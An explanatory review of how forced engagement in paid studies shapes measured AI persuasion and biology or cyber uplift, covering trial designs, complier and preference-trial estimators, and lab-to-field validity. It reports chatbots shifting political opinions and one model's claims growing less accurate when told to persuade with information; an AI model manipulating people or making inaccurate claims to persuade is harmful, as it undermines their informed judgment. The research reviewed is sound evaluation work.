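# Forced engagement in dangerous capability evaluations and what its results say about deployment risk

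## What forced engagement is and why it matters for risk thresholds

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. Some of these tests involve only the AI system. In others, researchers recruit people, give some of them access to the system, and measure its effect, such as whether it shifts their political opinions or helps them through a laboratory procedure or a hacking exercise. Researchers usually pay participants to follow instructions. In a persuasion experiment, a participant might have to discuss the minimum wage with a chatbot instructed to change their mind. But someone who opens a chatbot at home to plan a trip will probably never discuss the minimum wage with it, and if the chatbot starts arguing about it anyway, they can change the subject or close the window.

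Forced engagement is a study design in which payment, instructions or scheduling make participants engage with an AI system, a topic or a task for longer than they would choose. "Forced" is a slightly strong word for it, since participants consent and can quit. Most of them stay, though, and an effect measured among people who stay for the money may be much larger than the effect among people who are free to wander off. It can also be too small, if the people of real concern are more determined than anyone a study could hire. Either error could be costly, because results of this kind increasingly inform decisions about releasing AI systems, as Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, observe. (RCTs are randomized controlled trials, which assign people to groups by chance.)

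### What a study can compel

A study can require participants to use an AI tool, discuss a set topic, engage for a set length of time, or persist at a hard task. These requirements often come together, but a researcher can impose one without another. For example, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a trial unrelated to dangerous capabilities, told all participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day for 28 days, but assigned topics to only some of them. One group received set prompts on personal matters, another received set prompts on non-personal matters, and a third could talk about anything.

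Persuasion experiments usually fix the tool, the topic and some minimum length. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) assigned each participant one of eight political issues, each with a real UK petition attached, and had most of them discuss it with a chatbot for two to ten turns. Conversations averaged 4.9 turns. One of the experiments also varied the bonus for taking part, from 50 pence to £4. The first study in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) set an even lower minimum. It assigned participants either immigration or the minimum wage and required them to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds. These minimums take little effort to meet, but the engagement is still forced because participants have to have the conversation, and have it about the assigned issue.

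In biology and cyber studies, more of the pressure on participants is to keep working. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices difficult questions, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. (LLMs are large language models, and "in silico" means on a computer, with no laboratory work.) The researchers encouraged the group with AI access to use it. Most of the people doing the written tasks were hourly staff who got no reward for performance, which gave them little incentive to excel and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, little incentive to cheat.

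Requiring people to attend a study is different from requiring them to use the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial in which participants attended an average of 37 of 39 four-hour sessions. Yet among those with AI access, use ranged from near zero to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

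The cyber case looks similar. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 participants a series of attack chains (sequences of steps that make up an operation) and gave half the participants AI tools. Nearly everyone failed to finish the harder chains, with or without AI, so how far people got probably depended a good deal on their willingness to carry on after getting stuck.

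### Possible victims and stand-in attackers

In a persuasion experiment, the participant is the possible victim. The party that might do harm, perhaps a campaign or a company that controls a chatbot, would have to find an audience first in real life, but the experiment supplies one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, point out that paid survey experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot is "conditional on a persuasive conversation taking place". In their own field experiment, eight weeks of covert argument inside ordinary chatbot use moved opinion about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation did. They also quote an earlier paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others, who run paid experiments themselves and thought it unclear how far people would voluntarily keep up demanding political discussions with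 an AI outside a survey.

So a persuasion effect measured under forced engagement tends to overstate the risk, though not always. Survey participants have one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas a commercial chatbot may have detailed information about its user and months in which to repeat its message. Velez and colleagues give this as a reason the paid experiments might understate the danger, and it was partly why they ran a long field trial.

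The participant in a biology or cyber study stands in for the attacker. Real attackers choose their own projects and may have ideology, profit or a government salary to make them persist. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running human trials of AI assistance, and seven of the 16 studies they discussed aimed in some way at worst-case misuse. The experts explained that researchers can't recruit real adversaries for such studies, so they use students, professionals or specialists, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of adversaries. Because the difference is systematic, recruiting more students does not average it out.

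The direction of the error is harder to guess here, because the same design can overstate one attacker's effort and understate another's. An hourly wage and a fixed schedule may keep a student working in the lab long after a merely curious attacker would have given up. But a committed attacker might work for months, read every evening and ask friends for help. Studies often rule these things out to keep the comparison clean. Hong and colleagues, for instance, barred participants from studying the tasks at home.

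AI may also change how long people persist. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the opening questions of an attack chain. They interpret this as "onboarding", some mixture of basic skills and "motivation to continue", and advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. A study that made everyone continue would hide part of that effect, because the comparison group would continue too.

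Human stamina may also be becoming less important in cyberattacks, because AI agents can carry out long series of steps by themselves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the AI of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. A trial of how long a person will keep working is a weaker measure of the threat when an agent can keep working in their place.

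### Uplift, exposure, take-up and dose

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance from access to AI, compared with other available tools such as web search. Its size depends on the comparison as well as the AI. Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet; the measured uplift would presumably have been larger if the second group had worked from memory. Organisations also use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. The word also implies an improvement, though some trials have found none.

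The word "uplift" fits persuasion badly, since someone persuaded by a chatbot has not become better at anything. The neutral term is effect size, which is the measured difference between the treated group and the comparison group. Researchers give it in percentage points, as a ratio, or in standard deviations, which express a shift relative to how widely people's answers vary. The choice of unit affects how alarming a result sounds. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, while Aguirre and colleagues put novices' uplift on their easiest attack chain at 18 percentage points, though they call the evidence limited. A ratio means little without its starting point, because doubling a success rate adds one percentage point if the rate was 1% and forty if it was 40%.

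An effect size also depends on how much of the treatment reaches people. Exposure is whether a person receives the treatment at all, for example by having a conversation in which the AI argues for a position. Take-up is the share of people who use something when it is offered or available to them. Dose is how much of it they receive, such as words of argument or hours of AI use. Forced engagement tends to raise all three, which helps researchers detect an effect with a few hundred participants but makes it harder to infer what happens outside the study.

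Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paid conversation shifts support for a policy by 10 percentage points, and that one in twenty chatbot users would ever have such a conversation unprompted. The average shift across all users would then be half a percentage point. Even this figure assumes that voluntary conversations are as long and persuasive as paid ones, and that the people who seek them out are as easy to persuade as the paid participants.

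Someone who wants a bigger shift in opinion has to pay for more exposure. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that chatbot persuasion costs between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people into the conversation, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. It still concluded that the threat to democracies was small at the time, because campaigns could expand their traditional methods far more easily than they could get large numbers of voters to talk to a persuasive chatbot. It expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

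This arithmetic does not work for attackers. Hardly anyone would use an AI system's help with a biological weapon, so multiplying by the share who would makes almost any effect look negligible, even though those few people are the ones who matter. Paskov and colleagues make a related point, warning that policy decisions often depend much more on rare or adversarial behaviour than on averages. To assess the risk from attackers, one would want to know how many there are, how hard they would try and how much damage one success would do, and trials with recruited students do not measure any of these.

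A study can easily require participants to spend hours with an AI, but that does not guarantee they will use it well. Specialists interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, often found that participants with access to AI used it less than the researchers had expected, though some had seen participants rely on it too much. Zhang and colleagues found that AI systems working alone often outscored the novices who were using them.

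### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI companies and regulators use two kinds of threshold to decide when a system needs more protection. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or further review. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets it at the point where access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, relative to existing tools. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or regulator will accept. Aviation has used risk thresholds for decades. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives this example and sketches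 an AI version. For example, the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

Capability is easier to test than risk, so developers commonly use it as a proxy, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. Koessler and colleagues accept this for now because risk estimates for AI are still highly unreliable. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. A risk model connects capability to risk by mapping the pathways from factors such as a model's abilities to harm.

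An effect measured under forced engagement comes closer to measuring capability, since it shows what the AI does for, or to, someone who does engage. It is still an incomplete measure, because a more skilled or more motivated user might gain a lot from a model that doesn't help hourly-paid novices. Users might also gain more with practice. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people confuse how well users handle AI today with how well they would handle the same model after several years of practice. In persuasion, the actor whose ability is in question is the one deploying the chatbot. A large effect on a captive audience shows that the chatbot argues well, but it doesn't show whether that actor could gather an audience.

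The gap is wider for a risk threshold, which requires an estimate of the probability that harm will occur. That probability depends partly on how likely people are to engage in the first place, and forced engagement pushes this likelihood close to 100% by design, so assessors have to replace it with a realistic figure. If real attackers would try at least as hard as the participants did, and with at least as much skill, it may be reasonable to use the forced effect unchanged or even raise it. The effect needs to be lowered, perhaps by a lot, when most people would never have had the conversation. The difficulty is telling these cases apart and finding evidence for how much to scale the effect.

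## Study designs and what each one measures

How much to scale an effect measured under forced use depends on what the study estimated. Two trials of the same chatbot can report very different effects and both be correct if one averages over people who had to use it and the other over people who could choose to, because many people never use the tools they have access to. Common definitions don't separate these two effects. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* defines such a trial as one measuring the causal effect of "AI access or use", and *STREAM (ChemBio)* quotes a definition of uplift studies that also covers "access to and/or use of" a model.

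### Who engages, and who decides

Persuasion researchers usually combine forced exposure with a placebo. In one experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, while others watched a video unrelated to immigration. The placebo occupies the comparison group for a while, so the difference between the groups reflects the argument rather than the experience of taking a survey. The paper uses political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Forced exposure nearly guarantees that participants receive the message, so the experiment measures how far they accept it.

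In a looser design, a random half of the participants get access to AI and decide for themselves how much to use it. The laboratory biology trial by Hong and colleagues worked roughly like this. Comparing the two halves measures the average effect of access, counting people who barely used the AI along with heavy users.

If everyone can already get the tool, researchers can randomly encourage some people to use it, perhaps with a reminder, a training session or a small payment. They then don't need to keep a comparison group away from free chatbots, which is hard. The guidelines for AI trials list unsanctioned use by the control group as a threat to a study's validity.

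Researchers can also let people choose between options and record the results. This shows who picks what, but comparing people who chose differently mixes the effect of each option with existing differences between those people. In *Persuading the Enemy*, De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019) offered Americans an article on marijuana legalisation from Fox News (conservative) or MSNBC (liberal), or a piece from the Food Network. On a 100-point scale, people who picked Fox were 16 points more conservative about marijuana than people who picked MSNBC. But when the researchers assigned the articles at random, getting Fox instead of MSNBC moved opinion by about 4 points at most, so most of the 16-point gap must have existed before anyone read anything.

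In a crossover study, each participant works both with and without AI, in random order. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in skill between groups, so the study needs fewer participants. If participants' two scores have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover needs a quarter as many people as a trial with separate groups to reach the same precision. Amazon has used this design to evaluate its own AI.

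A crossover study can understate the gain from AI because people who use it first remember what they learned when they later work without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people score 50 without AI and 60 with it, but those who start with AI learn enough to score 54 when it is taken away. Their measured gain is 6 points, against 10 for those who start without it, so the average measured gain is 8. A break between the two periods doesn't help much if people retain what they learned. The design hardly works for persuasion, because researchers can't return people to the opinions they held before the conversation.

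Finally, researchers can run a field experiment on a working product, changing how it behaves for a random set of users who otherwise use it as they normally would. Exposure and dose are then close to those in ordinary use. The average effect is often small, so the study needs many users. It also needs either the cooperation of the product's operator or a convincing copy of the product. This design is not a realistic option for studying serious biological or cyber misuse, because researchers could not responsibly give dangerous help to randomly chosen users.

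| Design | What chance decides | What the comparison estimates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced exposure with a placebo | Whether people engage with the treatment or with something irrelevant | Average effect of engaging, across everyone recruited | Exposure is near 100%, whatever it would be outside |
| Random access with free use | Who gets access | Effect of access, at the take-up seen in the study | Light users dilute the effect, and the comparison group may find AI elsewhere |
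| Encouragement to use | Who gets a push to use a tool open to all | Effect of the push or, after rescaling, of use among people who responded to it | Silent on people who would use the tool anyway |
| Free choice between options | Nothing, unless the study adds forced arms | Share choosing each option; with forced arms, separate effects on choosers and avoiders | Results depend on the options, and samples must be large |
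| Crossover | The order of working with and without AI | Average effect within the same people | Learning carries over |
| Field experiment on a working product | Whose product changes | Effect of the change at ordinary exposure and dose | Small effects need many users, and some treatments are too dangerous |

### The effect of access and the effect on users

The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned the treatment. It counts all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they received the treatment. Excluding those who didn't use the AI would undermine the comparison, since nobody knows which members of the other group would also have ignored it. Because non-users are counted, the result depends on how much participants use the AI during the study. The same AI could show a large effect among keen participants and almost none among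 bored ones.

The complier average causal effect is the estimated effect on people who receive the treatment because of their assignment. It equals the intention-to-treat effect divided by the difference in exposure that assignment produced. In a hypothetical study, half of the people with access use the AI, a tenth of the comparison group use it anyway, and the access group scores 2 points higher. Assignment raised exposure by 40 percentage points, so the complier effect is 2 divided by 0.4, or 5 points. People who would use AI in either group, or in neither, add nothing to the gap between the groups, so the 40% whose behaviour changed must account for all of it.

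This calculation works only if participants are assigned to groups at random and one participant's assignment doesn't affect anyone else's results, as it could if participants shared AI answers. Assignment must also affect results only through use of the AI (the exclusion restriction). If people in the comparison group stop trying because they resent not getting the AI, the calculation wrongly attributes the resulting difference to the AI. There must be no participants who would use AI only if assigned to the group without it (the monotonicity condition). Assignment must also change exposure substantially, because dividing by a number close to zero greatly magnifies small errors.

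When the comparison group can't get the treatment, contrariness is impossible and the divisor is the share of the treatment group who took it up. Having several treatments makes the analysis harder, because people who refuse the one they were given may choose different alternatives. *A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) proposes first asking people for their favourite treatment. It assumes that among people with the same favourite, anyone who refuses an assignment goes back to that favourite, so they share a point of comparison. An AI trial could easily break this assumption if some participants who ignored the assigned chatbot went back to web search while others opened a rival chatbot.

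The formula also treats exposure as all or nothing, but AI use usually varies by degree. If researchers count anyone who typed a single prompt as exposed, they average in people who barely used the AI. If they count only people who used it for at least ten hours, someone who learned a good deal in nine hours violates the exclusion restriction, and the estimate will tend to be too high.

A complier effect therefore needs careful interpretation, and it excludes people who would have used the AI whichever group they were assigned to. If the chatbot is publicly available, those may be the people of most concern, such as an attacker who already pays for a subscription. Complier effects are easier to interpret in persuasion studies, and Velez and colleagues report one for covert argument by a chatbot.

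### Randomizing people to a forced arm or a choice arm

Political scientists who study partisan television have dealt with forced engagement for years. A typical experiment sat people in front of Fox News or MSNBC and measured their opinions afterwards, although most Americans watch neither. Medical researchers have a similar problem with patients who would refuse a treatment if given the choice. Both fields have adopted a design that randomly places some people in forced arms, where their treatment is assigned at random, and others in an arm where they choose. *When Audiences Can Tune Out* (Srinivasan, 2025) traces the design to a 1989 paper in medical statistics. *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection* (Gaines and Kuklinski, 2011) brought it to political communication.

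With two options, such as a political programme and a cooking show, the algebra is short. Call people who would pick the treatment choosers and everyone else avoiders. The share of choosers, *a*, is visible in the choice arm, and random assignment means it should be about the same in the forced arms, where nobody gets to choose. Let T be the average outcome under forced treatment, C the average under forced control, and S the average in the choice arm. Each one is a mixture of choosers and avoiders:

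T = *a* × (choosers, treated) + (1 − *a*) × (avoiders, treated)

C = *a* × (choosers, untreated) + (1 − *a*) × (avoiders, untreated)

S = *a* × (choosers, treated) + (1 − *a*) × (avoiders, untreated)

Avoiders go untreated in both S and C, so subtracting C from S cancels them out and leaves *a* times the effect on choosers. Choosers get the treatment in both T and S, so subtracting S from T leaves (1 − *a*) times the effect on avoiders. Dividing by the shares gives the two results:

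Effect on choosers = (S − C) / *a*

Effect on avoiders = (T − S) / (1 − *a*)

In an invented example, support for a policy averages 50 under forced control, 60 under forced treatment, and 50.3 in the choice arm, where one person in ten picks the treatment. The forced effect is 10 points. The effect on choosers is 0.3 divided by 0.1, or 3 points, and the effect on avoiders is 9.7 divided by 0.9, or about 10.8 points. Under free choice, the treatment raises the population average by only 0.3 points.

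Multiplying the forced effect by the share of people who would engage gives 10 times 0.1, or 1 point, which is more than three times too high. The forced average mostly reflects avoiders, who in this example are more affected by engaging but would never do so by choice.

Choosers are closely related to compliers. Comparing the choice arm with the forced-control arm is equivalent to running a trial in which one group has free access to the treatment and the other has none, and (S − C)/*a* is exactly the complier effect in that trial. *What Can We Learn From A Doubly Randomized Preference Trial?* analyzes the design this way. The forced-treatment arm adds the effect on avoiders, which an access trial can't measure because avoiders never take the treatment in it.

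All this assumes that a treatment has the same effect on a person whether they chose it or had it imposed on them. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, call this the assumption of no design effect. It could well fail with chatbots. Someone who argues with one out of curiosity may read its replies more closely than someone who has to finish a survey, or may enjoy winning and refuse to change their mind.

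### The cost of precision

This design needs many participants. Suppose that in the example above outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 and each arm has 1,000 people. The forced effect of 10 points would have a standard error of about 0.9, which is small relative to the effect. The difference between the choice arm and forced control would have the same standard error, but estimating the effect on choosers means dividing that difference by 0.1, which multiplies the standard error by ten. The estimate would be 3 points with a standard error of about 9. Reducing that standard error to 1 would take about 80,000 people per arm.

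Estimates from real studies can also be this imprecise. *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, a software package, includes data from the original study of attack ads, in which 233 Democrats rated the Republican presidential candidate John McCain. The ad's estimated effect was −10.0 points (standard error 9.7) on those who would choose it and 1.0 point (standard error 7.1) on those who would avoid it. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, even though about 40% of the Democrats with a choice picked the ad.

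A simpler method asks people what they would choose and then assigns everyone at random. Researchers can then compare the treatment's effect on people with different preferences without a choice arm, provided that people know and report their preferences. Knox and colleagues tested this assumption on 3,023 Americans. They asked everyone which of four television programmes they would pick, distracted them with other questions, and then let half of them actually choose. Of those who had said they wanted entertainment, 91% chose it, but only 78% of those who had said they wanted news from the opposing side chose that.

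The people who switched also differed from those who didn't. Among those who freely chose news from their own side, the ones who had earlier asked for entertainment rated what they watched 7 points lower on a 100-point scale. So the mismatch between what people asked for and what they chose is not just noise. Knox and colleagues therefore calculate the range of effects compatible with the data. This method also works with three or more options, where the simple formulas fail. The range can be wide enough to include zero even when the simpler method reports a clear effect.

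Another way to get better answers is to attach consequences to them. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025) asked people which vaccine information they wanted, then gave some of them what they had picked and others something different. Since their answers might determine what they got, people had a reason to be truthful.

Srinivasan measures willingness with money. Participants name the smallest payment they would accept to watch an ad, and then learn the wage on offer. If the wage is at least as high as their figure, they watch the ad and receive the wage, so nobody gains by exaggerating. This measures reluctance on a continuous scale rather than in two categories, and Srinivasan calculates that it needs about a third as much data to compare two groups. However, it excludes anyone who asks for more than the wage, and so leaves out the people most reluctant to watch the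 ad.

### Are choosers harder to persuade?

Partisan television seems to polarise political opinions more when people are forced to watch it than when they can choose what to watch. Arceneaux's *Partisan Media Are Not Destroying America* describes an experiment about the American health care debate in which some people had to watch a partisan programme, while others had a remote control and could switch between a few channels, including entertainment. Forced viewing polarised liberals and conservatives, and the effect was much smaller among people with the remote control, partly because fewer of them watched the partisan programme. But a companion experiment, which recorded preferences before assigning programmes, found that partisan shows had a larger polarising effect on people who preferred entertainment than on those who preferred news. Arceneaux and Johnson conclude that the people partisan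 news could influence most tend to avoid it.

Other studies show a less clear pattern. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues found almost the same effect on people who preferred entertainment (4 points) as on people who preferred Fox (3.5 points). In the experiment by Knox and colleagues, people who would choose the content sometimes responded more. Watching like-minded news instead of entertainment raised the share of people likely to discuss the clip with a friend by 32 percentage points among those who said they wanted such news, but by only 10 among those who said they wanted entertainment. Srinivasan found that an ad for gun control moved the issue up people's list of priorities only among those most willing to watch ads, though the confidence interval ran from almost nothing to two-thirds of a rank. An ad against gun control lowered support by a similar amount among willing and reluctant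 viewers.

This makes a universal discount for self-selection look unlikely. We would need data to know whether people who seek out political arguments with a chatbot are stubborn partisans or undecided voters who want help, and the answer may differ between products.

Results also depend on the alternatives offered. In the study by De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues, only 30% of people chose entertainment when there was one entertainment option. When the researchers offered several, such a large majority chose entertainment that studying the remaining news readers would have cost too much. Srinivasan shows that changing the alternative can reverse the apparent effect on choosers or avoiders, because a duller alternative pushes different people into the treatment. In a chatbot study, "talk about immigration or do nothing for five minutes" would recruit different choosers from "talk about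 immigration or ask about anything you like". The second choice is closer to how people use chatbots at home.

Researchers can avoid some of this artificiality by running the design on a real product. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) assigned some borrowers to the usual loan terms and others to structured payments, and let a third group choose, partly to see whether the borrowers who would save most were the ones who opted in.

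### How well study effects travel

A choice arm still takes place inside a study, and Srinivasan notes that there is little direct evidence that lab choices predict choices outside the lab. In that experiment, the payment people demanded to watch an ad was only modestly correlated with how often they said they skipped ads. Researchers have spent longer studying the wider question of whether effects found in studies hold up elsewhere, with mixed results.

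Nudges are small changes to things like letters and forms that aim to change behaviour. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two American nudge units, which work with government agencies. The academic trials raised take-up of the encouraged behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while the nudge units' trials raised it by an average of 1.4.

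However, this sixfold drop is a poor guide to forced engagement. The academic trials also took place in real settings, and DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to journals favouring impressive results, a problem made worse by small samples. The figure is more useful as a warning about published averages. Using it to scale down an AI result would mainly correct for selective publication, which might not affect an AI trial that was registered in advance and published regardless of its outcome.

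Jason Barabas and Jennifer Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, studied exposure more directly. They ran survey experiments that gave people facts about Medicare and immigration, and compared the results with the effects of the government's real announcements of the same facts. The survey experiments changed people's knowledge and attitudes. The real announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. They affected only people exposed to news coverage of them, and those effects were smaller than in the experiments and sometimes went the other way. As in the invented example above, low exposure and a weaker response among the exposed both reduced the overall effect.

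Field tests of political advertising have also tended to find smaller effects than laboratory tests. Srinivasan contrasts the gun ad results with those of an earlier field experiment, in which viewers remembered televised issue ads but were largely not persuaded by them. The ads and issues also differed, so the setting may not explain the difference in results.

Lab and field results agree in many cases. Alexander Coppock and Donald Green (2015) reviewed experiments that social scientists had run in parallel in both settings and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the results. This correlation is useful for judging which of two messages works better, but less useful for estimating risk, because a rank correlation would be perfect even if every effect in the field were a tenth of its laboratory size.

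Agreement between laboratory and field results also varies by subject. In *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, Gregory Mitchell (2012) compared 217 pairs of such results in psychology. Laboratory studies of work and organisations predicted field results most reliably, while social psychology effects were the most likely to reverse direction in the field. Large effects held up better than small ones. If the same pattern holds for AI studies, measured gains on practical tasks may carry over to the outside world better than changes of opinion, though none of these pairs involved a participant standing in for an attacker.

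## Persuasion in paid conversations

The largest tests of AI persuasion measure changes of opinion, and most follow a similar procedure. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest, covering 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues.

### A standard trial

The researchers recruited British adults through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. Participants first had to pass a short writing test. A consent form told them that the study might involve talking to an AI model. The software then picked a political issue at random. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing.

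Participants then talked with the model, which had instructions to move them towards a set position. The conversation lasted two to ten turns, each made up of one message from the participant and one reply. Afterwards, participants rated the same statements again, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the first of the three experiments, the researchers also asked participants for their ratings again a month later.

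Engagement is compulsory at several of these steps. The writing test removes people who won't write. Participants can't choose the issue, and they have to stay for two turns to collect a fixed fee. After that they could leave without losing any of the fee, yet conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reasonably infer that people found the discussion engaging, since anyone maximising their hourly earnings would have left after two turns. But these people had already set aside time for a survey that offered them nothing else to do.

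### How far opinions move

In the *Science* study, a conversation moved opinion by an average of 9.4 percentage points across all conditions. Participants who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved 6.1 points, and those who talked to the same model moved about 3 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

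Chatbots shifted opinion less in the contest voters knew best, the American presidential election. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 vote. The 2,306 participants moved by about 3 points on a 100-point scale running from one candidate to the other, and about a third of the shift remained after six weeks. The effects were two to three times as large in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, where vote choice shifted by roughly 10 percentage points among people who had planned to vote against the chatbot's candidate. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, opinion moved by 10 to 23 points, depending on people's starting views.

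Lin and colleagues suggest that further facts made little difference because Americans had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. The choice of topic alone can change the result severalfold, so an evaluation that tests only obscure policies will make a model look more dangerous than one that tests famous politicians.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compared chatbots with the kind of video that campaigns already use, in two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models. Chatbots raised the share of participants who supported in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. They raised opposition to a minimum wage increase by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video. The second comparison is weaker because a fault left participants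 with a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers estimated its effect by reweighting results from an earlier study to match the new participants. Anthropic's Claude models were generally the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

These comparisons are useful, but the amounts of exposure were unequal. The video ran for 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation lasted seven turns and included more than 600 words from the chatbot. The experiment also supplied an audience for both, whereas a campaign would have to find an audience for its chatbot.

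Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI against people. Their 6,923 participants held text conversations with a partner who might be a human or an AI, and the researchers did not say which. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters among them chose the issues. The first three experiments produced these results, compared with a chat about something non-political:

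| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Debaters returning after coaching | Eight more hours, using a tool built around the AI | 9.7 |
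| AI | Instructions to supply information | 13 to 14 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. These results are for a single conversation, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues list the cumulative effect of regular conversations as a question for future work.

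### Why attention is part of the treatment

The leading explanation for these effects is that AI supplies a lot of information. In the *Science* study, the researchers gave models one of eight strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and first drawing out the listener's views. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

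When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it became more persuasive, but the share of its claims that fact-checking rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have caused the increase in persuasiveness, because explicitly telling another model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested the explanation by holding the AI to roughly the speed and length of elite debaters, who took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Normally, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly. Under the restriction, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is strong evidence that volume matters, but the restriction changed speed, length and content together, so the number of claims may not account for the whole lead.

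In their Canadian and Polish experiments, Lin and colleagues told models not to use facts, and persuasion dropped. However, the instruction also banned rationality and critical thinking, and one of the paper's reviewers called it "extremely lobotomizing", so the drop may have had little to do with facts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* raises a similar objection, and found that the information instruction from the *Science* study had no overall advantage. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Dense information is probably an important means of persuasion, but some newer models persuade more when they aren't told to use it.

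If much of the persuasive effect comes from information, it depends on people reading that information. Over six turns with replies of 294 words, a participant is shown about 1,800 words. Someone paid to take part in a study will at least scroll through all of them, while someone who closes the window after the first reply has seen only a sixth of the text.

A short encounter may have more effect than its length would suggest. In the *Science* study, a 200-word message that takes about a minute to read had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a full conversation, which suggests that most of the effect comes from the first few hundred words. But participants had to read that message too, so the result doesn't show what people would do with a message they could ignore.

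### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* measured whether people act after being persuaded, which matters more than a change of opinion alone. After the conversation, participants could sign a real petition by entering their name and email address, and they could abandon the form at any point. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. The effect on donations was smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave the campaigning organisation an extra 8 pence on average, about 5% of their bonus.

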